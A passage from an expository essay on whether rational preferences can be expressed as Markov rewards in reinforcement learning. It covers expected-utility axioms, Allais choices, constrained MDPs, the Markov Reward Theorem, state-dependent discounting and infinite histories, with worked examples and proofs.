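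Thornley adds that Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms assume completeness, so they fail if completeness does. This is true of Gustafsson's arguments for the full-strength axioms. But his arguments against cycles of strict preference and against the choices that have done most to discredit independence do not assume completeness.

Incomplete preferences also raise a problem under uncertainty. Doody, in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, starts from the principle that if one option never does worse than another, you shouldn't prefer the other. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two boxes contains the egg and which the album, and someone adds a dollar to the left box. Both boxes offer the same even chance, so it seems the woman should take the left one for the dollar. But however the coin landed, she has no preference between the contents of the two boxes, even with the dollar.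 The right box therefore never does worse, and by the principle she shouldn't prefer the left. Doody argues that any plausible theory of incomplete preferences that obeys the principle has to violate transitivity. The unanimity rule of Dubra and colleagues stays transitive but breaks the principle, since both utility functions favour the left box. Defenders of incomplete goals therefore have to give up either the principle or transitivity, though giving up the principle seems tolerable.

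### Independence and the Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais proposed the most famous objection to independence in 1953. Imagine a draw from 100 tickets, with these prizes.

| | 1 ticket | 10 tickets | 89 tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Lottery 2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Lottery 3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Lottery 4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

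Many people prefer lottery 1 to lottery 2, because they don't want to risk a certain million. They also prefer lottery 4 to lottery 3, because they will probably win nothing either way and might as well try for the larger prize. If u(5) is the utility of $5 million, and so on, these preferences imply two inequalities.

- Lottery 1 over lottery 2: u(1) > 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1), so 0.11u(1) > 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5).
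- Lottery 4 over lottery 3: 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0), so 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5) > 0.11u(1).

The two conclusions contradict each other, so no utility function fits both choices, however much the person dislikes risk.

The table shows why this violates independence. In each pair, the last 89 tickets pay the same whichever lottery she picks, so they give her no reason to choose one over the other. If we cover up that column, lottery 1 is the same as lottery 3, and lottery 2 is the same as lottery 4.

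Gustafsson describes a general money pump that we can apply to this case. Suppose she would also prefer a certain $1 million to a ten-in-eleven chance of $5 million. She holds lottery 4, and someone offers to let her keep it if she pays $1. If she refuses and one of the first 11 tickets is drawn, she can swap her ten-in-eleven chance for a certain $1 million. She knows she would accept the swap, so refusing to pay amounts to holding lottery 3. She prefers lottery 4 minus $1 to lottery 3, so she pays. But she could have kept lottery 4 for free by refusing both offers. If she instead prefers the ten-in-eleven chance, a similar pump works when she starts with lottery 1. Gustafsson also has a longer version that covers people with no preference between the two.

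She could avoid the loss by making a plan and sticking to it. But if she then drew one of the 11 tickets, she would have to turn down a million dollars that she prefers to the gamble. Her plan is harder to defend than Thornley's policy, which never requires anyone to turn down an option they prefer.

Her other defence is that the table leaves out regret. If she won nothing in lottery 2, she would regret for years having thrown away a certain million, whereas winning nothing in lottery 4 would only be bad luck. If these are different outcomes, they can have different utilities. Suppose $5 million is worth 1.5, $1 million is worth 1, ordinary bad luck is worth 0 and throwing away a certain million is worth −10. The expected utilities are then 1 for lottery 1, 0.94 for lottery 2, 0.11 for lottery 3 and 0.15 for lottery 4, so both of the usual choices maximize expected utility.

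Gustafsson warns that if we could always distinguish outcomes in this way, no behaviour would violate an axiom. He allows us to treat two outcomes as different only when it is rational to care about the difference. But the defence fits the reward hypothesis quite well, because utilities belong to whole histories. If the agent observed the offer of a certain million and turned it down, the history already includes both facts. So someone who makes the Allais choices because of regret is not a counterexample to the hypothesis, though someone who makes them because she cares about the spread of possible results, whatever she would feel afterwards, still is.

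Gustafsson treats Daniel Ellsberg's puzzle as a violation of the same axiom. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on drawing red than black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice makes sense if there are fewer than 30 black balls, and the second if there are more. This puzzle is a weaker objection to the axiom in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, because their lotteries have known probabilities, but it is a problem for any principal who has to rank policies without knowing the odds.

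### Continuity and absolute priorities

Continuity rules out absolute priorities. In Gustafsson's example, someone prefers two candy bars to one, and one candy bar to sudden death, but will not accept any risk of death for the sake of a second bar. No utility function can represent these preferences. If two bars are worth 1 and death is worth 0, one bar must be worth less than 1, say 0.999999. She should then accept a one-in-two-million risk of death for the second bar.

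People accept small risks of death for minor pleasures all the time, even though the trade sounds outrageous. Someone who walks to the shop for a second candy bar, for example, accepts a small risk of a fatal accident on the way. Many goals that people describe as absolute priorities probably have a break-even point that nobody has worked out.

Some people might still insist on giving survival absolute priority, and the argument against them is weaker than the arguments for the other axioms. Gustafsson admits that his argument is only "almost" a money pump. He shows that a person with this priority would pay some fixed sum to remove a risk of death, however small the risk was. Someone could therefore collect that sum in return for practically nothing. But she does get a slightly smaller chance of dying, and if she gives survival absolute priority, she will think the money well spent. Gustafsson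 calls the consequences fanatical, but that doesn't show that her attitude is inconsistent.

The mathematician Melvin Hausner worked out utility theory without continuity in 1953. As Bowling and colleagues note, the result is a utility with several dimensions. We compare two options by their first numbers, and by their second numbers only if the first are equal. For the candy eater, the first number could be the chance of survival and the second the expected number of candy bars. Two bars for certain is (1, 2), one bar is (1, 1), and death is (0, 0). A gamble that gives two bars with probability p and otherwise death is (p, 2p). The gamble is worse than one bar if p is below 1 and better if p is 1, so there is no break-even point.

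Such preferences satisfy the other three axioms, but the exact reward hypothesis is false for them. This often matters little in practice, because if a designer has only finitely many policies to rank, a large enough weight on survival gives the same order as the dictionary rule.

Independence seems to matter more than the other three axioms to anything resembling expected utility. Hara, Ok and Riella (2015) found in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory* that independence is enough for a form of expected utility representation, provided that each option is at least as good as itself. Adding continuity, completeness and transitivity one at a time makes the representation more specific. Goals that violate independence, which engineers regularly write, are therefore a more serious challenge to the reward hypothesis than goals that violate one of the other axioms.

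### Objectives with constraints

A constrained Markov decision process has several reward functions. The agent must maximize the expected return from one while keeping the expected return from each of the others above some threshold. Csaba Szepesvári raised these problems against the reward hypothesis in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020). His examples are a government that wants to limit the spread of a virus while keeping the economy productive, and a self-driving car that must balance safety, efficiency and comfort. He thinks most problems are easiest to specify with more than one objective.

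Adding the rewards together with suitable weights, the obvious way to get back to a single reward, fails in a small example from Szepesvári. An agent starts in either a left or a right state. In the left state it can stay or move right, and in the right state it can only stay. The agent must maximize r₁ while keeping the expected value of r₂ nonnegative, and only the first step counts. Staying on the left earns 0 under both rewards, staying on the right earns 1 under both, and moving from left to right earns 1 under r₁ but −1 under r₂.

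Suppose the agent starts on the left with probability 0.8 and, when it does, stays there with probability p. The expected value of r₁ is 1 − 0.8p and that of r₂ is 0.8p − 0.6. To satisfy the constraint, p must be at least 0.75. The best policy is therefore to stay three times out of four, which gives an expected r₁ of 0.4. Always staying gives only 0.2, and always moving violates the constraint.

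The two rewards can be combined into a single reward, r₁ + λr₂, where λ is a positive weight. Always moving is best if λ is below 1, and always staying is best if λ is above 1. If λ is exactly 1, every policy scores 0.4, including those that violate the constraint. So no weight makes the correct policy the only best one. No other reward for these states and actions would either, because the expected reward changes at a constant rate with p and so is never highest only at a value of p between the two extremes.

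*Reward Is Enough For Convex MDPs* extends this negative result to a broad class of goals, including constrained problems, by showing that fixed reward functions cannot express them. It recasts each problem as a game in which one player chooses the policy and the other keeps changing the reward. This does not rescue the hypothesis, even though the agent still receives a single number at each step. The solution depends on how the reward would change if the agent behaved differently, so the goal is no longer to maximize the sum of a given reward.

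Bowling and colleagues argue that a constrained objective violates two of the axioms, independence and continuity. They interpret the objective as a preference relation in which any option that satisfies the constraint beats any option that violates it, and options that satisfy it are ranked by expected r₁. Their printed example appears to treat one outcome as satisfying the constraint in the first case and violating it in the second, but it is easy to find numbers that give a valid example.

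Suppose the goal is to maximize expected r₁ while keeping expected r₂ at least 0. Let X = (1, 0), Y = (3, −1) and Z = (0, 1) be three options, each written as its expected values of r₁ and r₂. X is better than Y because Y violates the constraint. An equal mixture of X and Z gives (0.5, 0.5), while an equal mixture of Y and Z gives (1.5, 0). Both mixtures satisfy the constraint, and the one with Y is better because it has the higher r₁. Mixing X and Y with the same third option has reversed the preference between them, which violates independence.

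For continuity, take (3, 0), (1, 0) and (0, −1), ordered from best to worst. A mixture that gives (3, 0) with probability p and (0, −1) otherwise has an expected r₂ of p − 1. This is negative when p < 1, so the mixture is worse than (1, 0). When p = 1, the mixture is (3, 0) itself, which is better. Again, no value of p makes the mixture exactly as good as (1, 0).

The independence violation arises because the constraint applies to an average. Z has more r₂ than the constraint requires, which makes up for the shortfall in Y. Whether that is reasonable depends on what r₂ measures. If it measures the unused part of a water budget, water saved on one occasion can be used on another. If it measures the safety of pedestrians, it is much less clear that unusual caution on one trip makes up for recklessness on the next.

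We can interpret the result in two ways. The first is that the reward hypothesis is false. In a narrow version described by Szepesvári, the hypothesis is that a single reward function is enough for any problem we want an agent to solve. Constrained problems contradict this, since people set constrained goals deliberately and can explain exactly what they want.

Bowling and colleagues favour the second interpretation, on which constrained objectives do not always count as goals in the relevant sense. The money pump argument for independence supports this view. Suppose an agent holds an even chance of Y or Z. If the coin selects Y, the agent would swap it for X, because Y on its own violates the constraint. Expecting this, it would give up 0.1 of r₁ in advance to prevent the swap, since (1.4, 0) is better than (0.5, 0.5). It therefore loses 0.1 of r₁ to keep a gamble it could have kept without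 any loss. Szepesvári's example has the same instability, because the best policy sometimes moves right from the left state. Once the agent knows that it is on the left, its expected r₂ from then on is negative unless it stays, so a constraint imposed afresh at that point would forbid moving.

A defender of constraints can answer that the constraint was never meant to be imposed again later. Szepesvári's definition fixes the starting probabilities, and the constraint applies to the whole plan as seen from the start. A program that carries out its original policy never makes the bad trade. Gustafsson rejects this resolute approach for people, but a machine can easily follow it. The money pump therefore shows that a constrained objective is defined from a particular moment, and that the agent can't work out what to do later by solving the same problem again. It doesn't show that the objective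 is useless or confused.

If such objectives are goals, the exact reward hypothesis is false. Excluding them would limit the hypothesis to a narrower class of goals than Sutton's "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". However, people may not mean their constraints literally. A literal constraint ranks (0, 0) above (1000, −0.001), so no benefit could justify even the smallest average shortfall. Most people who set a water budget would not accept that. They have a trade-off in mind and use a threshold to avoid spelling it out, and a single reward might express that trade-off. But no fixed reward can express the goal of someone who does mean the constraint literally.

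## From a utility function to a sum of rewards

The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms imply that every history has a utility, but the utilities of different histories need not be related. With a Markov reward, the utility of every possible month of plant care must be computed from the plant robot's four rewards and at most four discounts. This is possible only if the owner's preferences follow a certain pattern over time.

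Let t·h be the history that starts with the transition t and continues with the history h. Let t·L be the lottery that draws a history h from the lottery L and returns t·h. Let ε be the empty history, which has no transitions.

### Ignoring the past when comparing futures

In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add one axiom to the usual four and call it memorylessness. Suppose the history τ ends in some state, and L and M are lotteries over what happens from that state on. Then

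τ·L ≿ τ·M if and only if L ≿ M.

Suppose a traveller can reach a town by the coast road or the motorway, and then eat at a good restaurant or a bad one. If she prefers the good restaurant when she considers dinner on its own, memorylessness requires her to prefer it whichever road she took.

With this axiom, each transition t has a reward r(t) and a positive multiplier m(t) such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + m(t)·u(h), with u(ε) = 0.

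The proof uses the uniqueness part of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, by which two utility functions for the same preferences can differ only by a positive scale factor and an added constant. Memorylessness means that the preferences over futures L are the same whether or not t comes first, so u(t·L) and u(L) are both utility functions for those preferences. Therefore u(t·L) = m(t)u(L) + r(t), where m(t) is the positive scale factor and r(t) is the constant.

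This already replaces a separate number for every history with two numbers for every transition. It also means the best policy can depend on the present state alone, provided that every policy has a well-defined value. The past multiplies the utility of each possible future by a positive number and adds a constant, and neither changes which future is best.

But the multiplier can be any positive number, including one above 1, and this permits some odd preferences. Suppose the coast road has a reward of 1 and a multiplier of 0.1, the motorway has a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 5, and the good restaurant is worth 2 and the bad one 1. The coast road followed by the good restaurant then has a utility of 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.2, while the motorway followed by the bad restaurant has a utility of 0 + 5 × 1 = 5. She prefers the second trip, although its road and restaurant are both worse, because dinner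 matters to her fifty times as much after the motorway.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend memorylessness by arguing that, in a Markov world, the present state contains everything relevant to predicting the future, so it is reasonable that it should also contain everything relevant to comparing futures. But predicting and evaluating can require different information. A promise someone made last week may have no effect on what can happen next, yet a principal may still care whether the robot keeps it. Memorylessness is plausible only if the state includes whatever she cares about, as well as whatever affects the future.

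### When rewards simply add up

To get an undiscounted sum of rewards, every multiplier has to be 1. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh achieve this with a stronger axiom, additivity. Let τ₁ and τ₂ be two histories that end in the same state, let L and M start from that state, and let N and K be any lotteries. Then for every probability p,

p(τ₁·L) + (1 − p)N ≿ p(τ₁·M) + (1 − p)K

if and only if the same holds with τ₂ in place of τ₁.

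They concede that this is difficult to interpret. The axiom allows N and K to differ, and if K is somewhat better than N, the left side is preferred only when L is better than M by enough to make up for it. The axiom therefore requires that the past not affect how much better one future is than another, whereas memorylessness requires only that it not affect which is better. The traveller violates additivity because the good restaurant is 0.1 better than the bad one after the coast road and 5 better after the motorway. Additivity would require her to like the coast road followed by the good restaurant at least as much as the motorway followed by the bad one.

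The proof that m(t) = 1 takes a few lines. Let h be a history that can follow t and whose utility isn't 0. An even chance of h or ε is obviously as good as an even chance of ε or h. By additivity, we can put t in front of the first item on each side:

½(t·h) + ½ε ∼ ½t + ½h.

In utilities, after doubling, this is r(t) + m(t)u(h) = r(t) + u(h). Since u(h) is not 0, m(t) must be 1.

A designer can still express a fixed discount in this framework by changing the environment. If the process has a one in ten chance of ending after each step, a reward n steps later counts only if the process lasts that long. This has the same effect on expected returns as a discount of 0.9.

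A third, still stronger axiom, path-obliviousness, requires that only the starting and final states matter. The utility of a history that goes from s to s′ is then φ(s′) − φ(s), where φ gives each state a number called its potential. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest chess, tennis and freestyle swimming as examples, in contrast to gymnastics and diving, where judges score the whole performance. The plant owner's preferences are not path-oblivious, because she cares about the water bill as well as the soil. If she cared only about the soil on the last day, the robot could receive +1 whenever dry soil became moist, −1 whenever moist soil became dry, and 0 otherwise.

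### Temporal γ-indifference

Bowling and colleagues approach the problem by asking how a preference relation can express amounts. Suppose someone prefers A to B by exactly as much as she prefers C to D. In utilities, u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D), which rearranges to ½u(A) + ½u(D) = ½u(B) + ½u(C). This is the same as being indifferent between two lotteries:

½A + ½D ∼ ½B + ½C.

So we can ask her how strong her preferences are without mentioning utilities. If she prefers A to B α times as much as she prefers C to D, the same rearrangement gives a pair of lotteries with probabilities 1/(1 + α) and α/(1 + α).

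Their fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, applies this to putting a transition in front of two options. For every transition t there is a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all lotteries A and B over histories,

[1/(1 + γ(t))](t·A) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))]B ∼ [1/(1 + γ(t))](t·B) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))]A.

In terms of utility, this means u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)·(u(A) − u(B)). Experiencing t first shrinks every difference in utility between later options by the same factor, γ(t).

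Suppose t is a day of waiting, A is a holiday and B is a visit to the dentist. The agent has an even chance of A or B and must choose which of the two would be delayed by a day. If γ(t) = 1, the axiom requires her to be indifferent. If she would rather delay the dentist than the holiday, her γ(t) is below 1.

The Markov Reward Theorem of Bowling and colleagues is that a preference relation satisfies all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r(t) for each transition and a utility function u with

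u(ε) = 0 and u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h),

whose expected value ranks lotteries as the preference relation does.

Here is the proof. Suppose the five axioms hold. The first four give a utility function, and we can shift it so that u(ε) = 0. Define r(t) as u(t), the utility of the history that consists of t alone. Now apply the fifth axiom with A = h and B = ε. Since the two lotteries are equally good, their expected utilities are equal:

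[1/(1 + γ(t))]u(t·h) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))]u(ε) = [1/(1 + γ(t))]u(t) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))]u(h).

Multiplying by 1 + γ(t) and using u(ε) = 0 gives u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

For the other direction, suppose such a reward exists. The first four axioms hold for anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility. For the fifth, the formula extends from single histories to lotteries by averaging, so

u(t·A) − γ(t)u(A) = r(t) = u(t·B) − γ(t)u(B).

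Hence u(t·A) + γ(t)u(B) = u(t·B) + γ(t)u(A), and dividing by 1 + γ(t) gives the axiom.

Applying the formula repeatedly along a history gives a return whose discount depends on each transition, so ranking policies by expected return again matches the principal's preferences.

The proof is short because the fifth axiom comes close to assuming the conclusion. The theorem is still informative because the axiom refers only to a person's choices between lotteries. We can therefore ask whether her choices satisfy it, and the theorem shows that no further assumption is needed for a Markov reward.

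### An example that works and one that fails

Suppose a person's history consists of the things she eats. Eating chocolate is the transition a, and eating an apple is the transition b. Her utility is 0 for eating nothing, u(a) = 2 for chocolate, u(b) = 1 for an apple, and u(a·b) = 2.5 for chocolate followed by an apple.

If she has a Markov reward, then r(a) = 2 and r(b) = 1. The formula gives u(a·b) = 2 + γ(a) × 1 = 2.5, so γ(a) = 0.5. The discount after chocolate has to be the same whatever comes next, so the utility of two chocolates in a row must be u(a·a) = 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.

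We can test the prediction by offering her a choice. If two chocolates are worth 3 and one is worth 2, she should be indifferent between one chocolate for certain and a two-thirds chance of two chocolates (otherwise nothing).

Now suppose she wants a 10 in 11 chance of two chocolates before she will give up a guaranteed one. Then u(a·a) = 2.2, because 10/11 × 2.2 = 2. The second chocolate adds only 0.2, so γ(a) would have to be 0.1, but the apple requires it to be 0.5, so no Markov reward fits both.

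She is rational and satisfies the four original axioms, since we described her entirely by her utilities. She gets tired of chocolate. At first she prefers chocolate to an apple (2 against 1), but after one chocolate she prefers an apple to more chocolate (2.5 against 2.2). This violates both memorylessness and the fifth axiom.

The plant owner who minds only two dry days in a row fails the same test. A single dry day has utility 0, so its reward is 0, and two dry days in a row should have a utility of 0 + γ × 0 = 0. Their utility for her is −1, so no value of γ gives the right result.

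Her case also depends on what counts as a transition. For Bowling and colleagues, a transition is an observation and an action, so it includes only one morning's soil. For Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, it is a state, an action and the next state, so two dry days in a row form a single transition, which can have a reward of −1. But even rewards on these longer transitions couldn't express the preference of an owner who minded only three dry days in a row. The strictness of the fifth axiom therefore depends on how much of the past the designer includes in each transition.

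### How the two sets of axioms fit together

Bowling and colleagues prove that temporal γ-indifference with every γ(t) equal to 1 is equivalent to additivity, given the first four axioms. They also state that temporal γ-indifference is equivalent to memorylessness if γ(t) may be any nonnegative number. But their proof assumes that γ(t) is positive, and the statement is false if γ(t) is 0.

To see why, consider what happens to the fifth axiom when γ(t) = 0. The terms in which A and B appear on their own disappear, leaving t·A ∼ t·B for all A and B, so nothing that happens after t matters. Memorylessness would then require A ∼ B as well, and the person would have to be indifferent between everything. Someone who cares about a game of chess but not about anything after it satisfies temporal γ-indifference and violates memorylessness.

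For people who are not indifferent between everything, memorylessness and temporal γ-indifference overlap. Both axioms allow discount factors above 0 and up to 1, but memorylessness also allows factors above 1, and temporal γ-indifference also allows a factor of 0. Bowling and colleagues chose to include the upper limit of 1 in their axiom, and the proof of their theorem would work just as well without it.

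A discount factor of 0 between games suits separate episodes, but if an agent plays one game after another, that discount removes all later games from the return measured from the start of the first game. A policy that plays the first game well and resigns every later one therefore ties with a policy that plays them all well. A designer who cares about every game has to use a positive discount between games.

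### Why adding a constant to rewards matters

Adding a constant to a utility function does not change the preferences it represents, but adding a constant to every reward can, because longer histories include the constant more times. In the Markov Reward Theorem, r is unique only up to multiplication by a positive number. Doubling every reward, for example, doubles every utility and leaves the discounts unchanged.

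Suppose a robot fetching compost receives a reward of −1 for each step, with no discounting, and can choose a route of two steps or five. The short route has a return of −2 and the long one −5. If the designer adds 2 to every reward to avoid negative numbers, the returns become 2 and 5, and the robot should now take the long route.

The constant doesn't change the ranking of policies if the discount is the same for every transition and we compare policies over the same number of steps, because every policy then gains the same amount. So a ranking of policies alone may not determine the constant, even though the principal's preferences between short and long histories do. When discounts vary, the constant can change the ranking, because an agent that avoids transitions with low discounts collects more of it.

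### Why one fixed discount is not enough

Most reinforcement learning researchers use the same discount factor for every transition. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) showed that this rules out some preferences that look rational. In the paper's example, an agent walks forever along the side of a cliff on a high, middle or low path. It can step down one level at a time but can't climb back up. Pitis assigns these utilities:

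| Route | Utility |
|---|---|
| High path forever | 50 |
| Middle path forever | 0 |
| Low path forever | 100 |
| From the middle path, step down at once | 80 |
| From the middle path, walk one more step, then step down | 70 |
| From the high path, step down twice at once | 70 |
| From the high path, walk one more step, then step down twice | 60 |

No fixed discount fits because, under a fixed discount γ, leaving the path one step later always lowers the value by the same fraction, 1 − γ, of the gap between leaving now and staying forever. If each step along the path gives reward R, staying forever is worth F = R/(1 − γ). If leaving now is worth v, leaving one step later is worth R + γv, which is lower than v by (1 − γ)(v − F).

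In the table, one step's delay lowers utility by 10 on either path. But the gap is 70 − 50 = 20 on the high path and 80 − 0 = 80 on the middle path. The high path therefore needs a discount of 0.5 and the middle path a discount of 0.875. If we use the same discount for both paths and keep the other utilities, the middle path forever is always 10 better than the high path forever, when it should be 50 worse.

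Bowling and colleagues point out that episodic tasks give a simpler reason to vary the discount, since it is 0 when the episode ends and positive before that. In 2017, Martha White proposed discounts that depend on the transition, for practical reasons. Pitis justified them with decision theory by adding three axioms to the usual four.

- If two policies would produce exactly the same process from a given state, the agent is indifferent between them.
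- The agent ranks plans in the same way just before an action and just after it, before it learns the action's result (dynamic consistency).
- Following a policy for n steps and then switching to another becomes as good as following it forever, in the limit as n grows (horizon continuity).

From these he derived a formula like the one above, with a reward and a discount for each state and action. His discounts can exceed 1, provided later rewards fade in the long run. Suppose an agent tries to stay on the high path but slips to the middle path half the time, and then steps down at once. With a reward of 25 and a discount of 1.2, the utility U of this policy satisfies U = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5U + 0.5 × 80), so U = 182.5. The return would grow without limit if the agent never slipped, but that has probability zero.

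Earlier economists had argued that discounts can't exceed 1, because repeatedly adding the same transition to the start of a history could then make its utility grow without limit. Pitis replies that a chess player doesn't need to evaluate an impossible game in which White plays the same pawn move forever. Bowling and colleagues can't use this reply as easily, because their principal has preferences over all finite histories, including those that can't occur. But their theorem allows unbounded utilities, since an undiscounted sum can keep growing as the history gets longer.

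Pitis also applies the axioms to different objects, pairs of a state and a policy that he calls prospects, because a history doesn't show what the agent risked. If a walker passes a swamp without falling in, her history doesn't show what she would have done in the swamp. Lotteries over histories can include that risk, since falling in would be one of the possible histories. It is also easier to ask people which of these lotteries they prefer. Pitis admits that people would find it hard to express preferences between prospects, because an agent only chooses between prospects that start from the same state.

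A fixed discount can still identify the best policy. For any γ below 1, Pitis gives each action in each state the reward

R(s, a) = U*(s, a) − γ·E[U*(s′)],

where U*(s, a) is the utility of taking the action a in the state s and acting optimally afterwards, and U*(s′) is the utility of acting optimally from the next state. With γ = 0.9, the agent on the cliff gets −3 for staying on the high path, −2 for stepping down from it, −2 for staying on the middle path, −10 for stepping down from that, and 10 for each step on the low path. Stepping down at once is then the best policy from both upper paths, as it should be. But the high path forever is worth −30 and the middle path forever −20, so the ranking of these two poor policies is wrong.

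Pitis considers this potentially serious, because an agent may never find the best policy and may have to choose between poor ones. Writing these rewards also poses a practical problem, because the designer must already know how much optimal behaviour is worth from every state and so has little need for the agent to work it out.

Discounts that vary by transition still can't represent every attitude to time. Suppose someone would rather have $100 today than $110 tomorrow, but would rather have $110 in 101 days than $100 in 100 days. Adding the same hundred-day wait to both options reverses her preference, which no discount between 0 and 1 can do. Recent work on more flexible discounting includes *AdaGamma* (2026), on state-dependent discounts, and *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), on general discounting for risk-sensitive agents.

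### Histories that never end

The theorem covers finite histories. For tasks that never end, Bowling and colleagues prefer one policy to another if it is better at every time horizon beyond some point. This rule covers several standard objectives.

Suppose policy A earns 1 at every step, while policy B earns 10 at the first step and 0.9 at every later one. Without discounting, B is ahead at first, the two are level after 91 steps, and A is ahead from then on, so A is better. This agrees with the average-reward objective, which is to earn the most per step in the long run. If one policy has a higher average, its total reward eventually exceeds the other's by an amount that grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. If the averages are equal, the policy whose total stays ahead is better. For example, a policy that earns 5 once and then 1 forever beats one that always earns 1, because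 it stays 4 ahead.

With a fixed discount of 0.9, A's return approaches 10 and B's approaches 18.1, so B is better. Only the discount has changed, not the rewards. The principal's preferences determine the discount and therefore which objective applies, even if she has never thought about it in those terms.

The rule can leave two policies unranked. If policy A's undiscounted total alternates between 1 and 0 forever while policy B's remains at 0.5, neither stays ahead. So completeness for lotteries over finite histories doesn't guarantee a complete ranking of policies. The example is consistent with the theorem, because the principal's ranking and the reward's ranking both leave A and B unranked.

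The rule also doesn't guarantee that a best policy exists. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes an agent that can press a button once for a reward of 1 − 1/t, where t is the step at which it presses. Without discounting, the agent should press eventually, but it always does better by waiting one more step.

Wyeth and Hutter study AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI weighs a vast range of possible environments and chooses the policy with the highest expected return. Their paper replaces the return with any continuous utility function over finite or infinite histories. A utility function is continuous if a long enough opening stretch of a history determines its utility to any desired precision. A best policy then always exists. Discounted sums of bounded rewards are continuous if the discounts have a finite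 total, so ordinary rewards are a special case. The button's utility isn't continuous, because even after a million steps of waiting, the agent might still press the button or might never press it.

Wyeth and Hutter note that theorems connecting preferences to rewards, such as Bowling and colleagues' theorem, typically rely on Markov assumptions that don't hold for AIXI. Bowling and colleagues, however, allow the environment to depend on the whole past, and their Markov assumption is about the principal's preferences. A principal who satisfies the fifth axiom therefore has a Markov reward even in AIXI's world. A more general utility function is useful for principals who don't satisfy it.

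General utilities also raise the question of how much an interrupted history is worth, because some of the environments that AIXI considers stop producing observations. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, a safe action earns a reward of 1 at each step. A risky action earns 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is an even chance that the history stops before the reward arrives. The rewards at successive steps have weights of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. If stopping is death and all later rewards count as zero, always taking the risky action is worth ⅔ and always taking the safe one is worth 1. If stopping instead means that the agent doesn't know what happens next, and it assumes the worst, then with a lowest possible reward of 1 the risky policy is worth 4/3 and is better than the safe one. The axioms for a single principal don't settle which interpretation to use, since that depends on what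 she thinks an interrupted history is worth.

### When the designer sees more than the agent

For objective goals, where the reward comes from outside the agent, Bowling and colleagues apply the same five axioms to histories of the designer's observations. If her preferences satisfy the axioms, she can compute the rewards and send them to the agent.

They have her multiply each reward by the accumulated discount before she sends it, so the agent only has to add up what it receives. The same event then produces different rewards on different days. With a discount of 0.9, leaving moist soil alone earns 2 on the first day and about 0.09 on the thirtieth. They mention sending the reward and the discount separately but don't adopt this alternative, because agents normally receive a single number.

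A designer can also use this arrangement to express goals that depend on the past. The owner who minds two dry days in a row can write down each evening whether the soil was dry, and treat the note as part of what she observes. A dry day with "dry yesterday" on the note is then a different transition from a dry day without it, so it can have its own reward. Bowling and colleagues suggest requiring the fifth axiom to hold only for histories in which the notes match what happened.

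Pitis describes how to find the smallest adequate note. Two histories can share a note if they end in the same state and the principal ranks all possible continuations the same way after both. For someone who gets tired of chocolate, the note might record how many pieces she has eaten recently. But some preferences need infinitely many different notes. If we allow notes of any length, the designer can write down the entire past and the fifth axiom no longer rules anything out, so it is more useful to ask how much memory a goal's reward needs.

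### Computing the reward from preferences

The algorithm of Bowling and colleagues uses only the empty history, each transition t on its own, and each transition twice in a row (t·t). For the plant robot, that makes nine histories. The steps are as follows.

1. Sort these histories from worst to best by asking the principal to compare them.
2. For each one, find the mixture of the worst and the best that she considers exactly as good. This gives its utility, as in the fruit example.
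3. Shift the utilities so that the empty history has utility 0.
4. Set r(t) = u(t).
5. Set γ(t) = u(t·t)/u(t) − 1.

The theorem gives u(t·t) = r(t) + γ(t)u(t) and u(t) = r(t), so u(t·t) = u(t)(1 + γ(t)), and the discount is γ(t) = u(t·t)/u(t) − 1. If leaving moist soil alone has a utility of 2 and doing so twice has a utility of 3.8, the discount is 3.8/2 − 1 = 0.9.

The formula fails when r(t) = 0, because it then divides zero by zero. This happens with the rewards the plant owner chose at the start, where leaving dry soil dry earns 0. We can still find γ(t) by following t with any history h whose utility is not 0, which gives γ(t) = (u(t·h) − r(t))/u(h).

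The printed search for break-even mixtures also needs correcting. When the principal prefers a history to the current mixture, the procedure increases the chance of the worst outcome, which makes the mixture less attractive. The steps also don't shrink as they should, so reversing the direction isn't enough. Bisection, which halves the remaining interval each time, works and finds the break-even chance to within a thousandth in ten questions. The theorem doesn't depend on these faults in the pseudocode.

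A more important limitation is that the algorithm assumes the five axioms hold. For the person who gets tired of chocolate, it would compute γ(a) = 0.1 from u(a) = 2 and u(a·a) = 2.2. It would then give chocolate followed by an apple a utility of 2.1 instead of 2.5, with no sign of the error. A designer can catch this error by asking about a few histories that the algorithm doesn't use, such as chocolate followed by an apple, and comparing the answers with its predictions.

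## Goals stated as behaviour in a given environment

So far, the principal has ranked histories without needing to know anything about the environment. But designers often already know which states and actions the agent will have, and they state the goal as behaviour, such as watering dry soil and leaving moist soil alone. Whether a reward can express such a goal depends on how much the designer says about behaviour.

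### One prescribed policy

Suppose the goal is a single policy that prescribes one action in each state. The designer can give a reward of +1 for the prescribed action and −1 for any other, as in the plant robot example at the start. With a fixed discount γ below 1, no policy's return can exceed 1 + γ + γ² + …, which is 1/(1 − γ). The prescribed policy always achieves exactly this return, and taking a different action n steps after the start reduces the return by 2γⁿ. So the prescribed policy is optimal in every environment with those states and actions.

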